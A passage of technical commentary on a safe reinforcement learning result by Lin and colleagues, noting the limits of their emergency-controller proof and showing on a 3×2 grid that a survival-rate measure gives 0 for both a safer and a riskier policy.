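Lin and colleagues prove that their emergency controller becomes completely safe in the limit of endless training if every safe state has an emergency action that rules out the hazard. The proof doesn't cover the random exploration during training or the policy after a fixed number of moves. It also assumes that the agent can get from any safe state to any other without leaving the safe states, which isn't true of the car.

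On the 3×2 grid, neither condition holds. Both actions in s0 may lead into the hazard, and a robot in a trap can't get out. The survival measure itself would also be of little use there. It is the rate at which the probability of still being safe shrinks as the run gets longer:

λ = lim (1/n) · log Pr(no hazard in the first n moves), as n → ∞.

Under the south policy, the probability of still being safe levels off at 0.9. For a robot that tries east once before turning south, it levels off at 0.36. Since neither probability keeps shrinking, λ is 0 for both policies, and maximizing λ does not favor the safer one.
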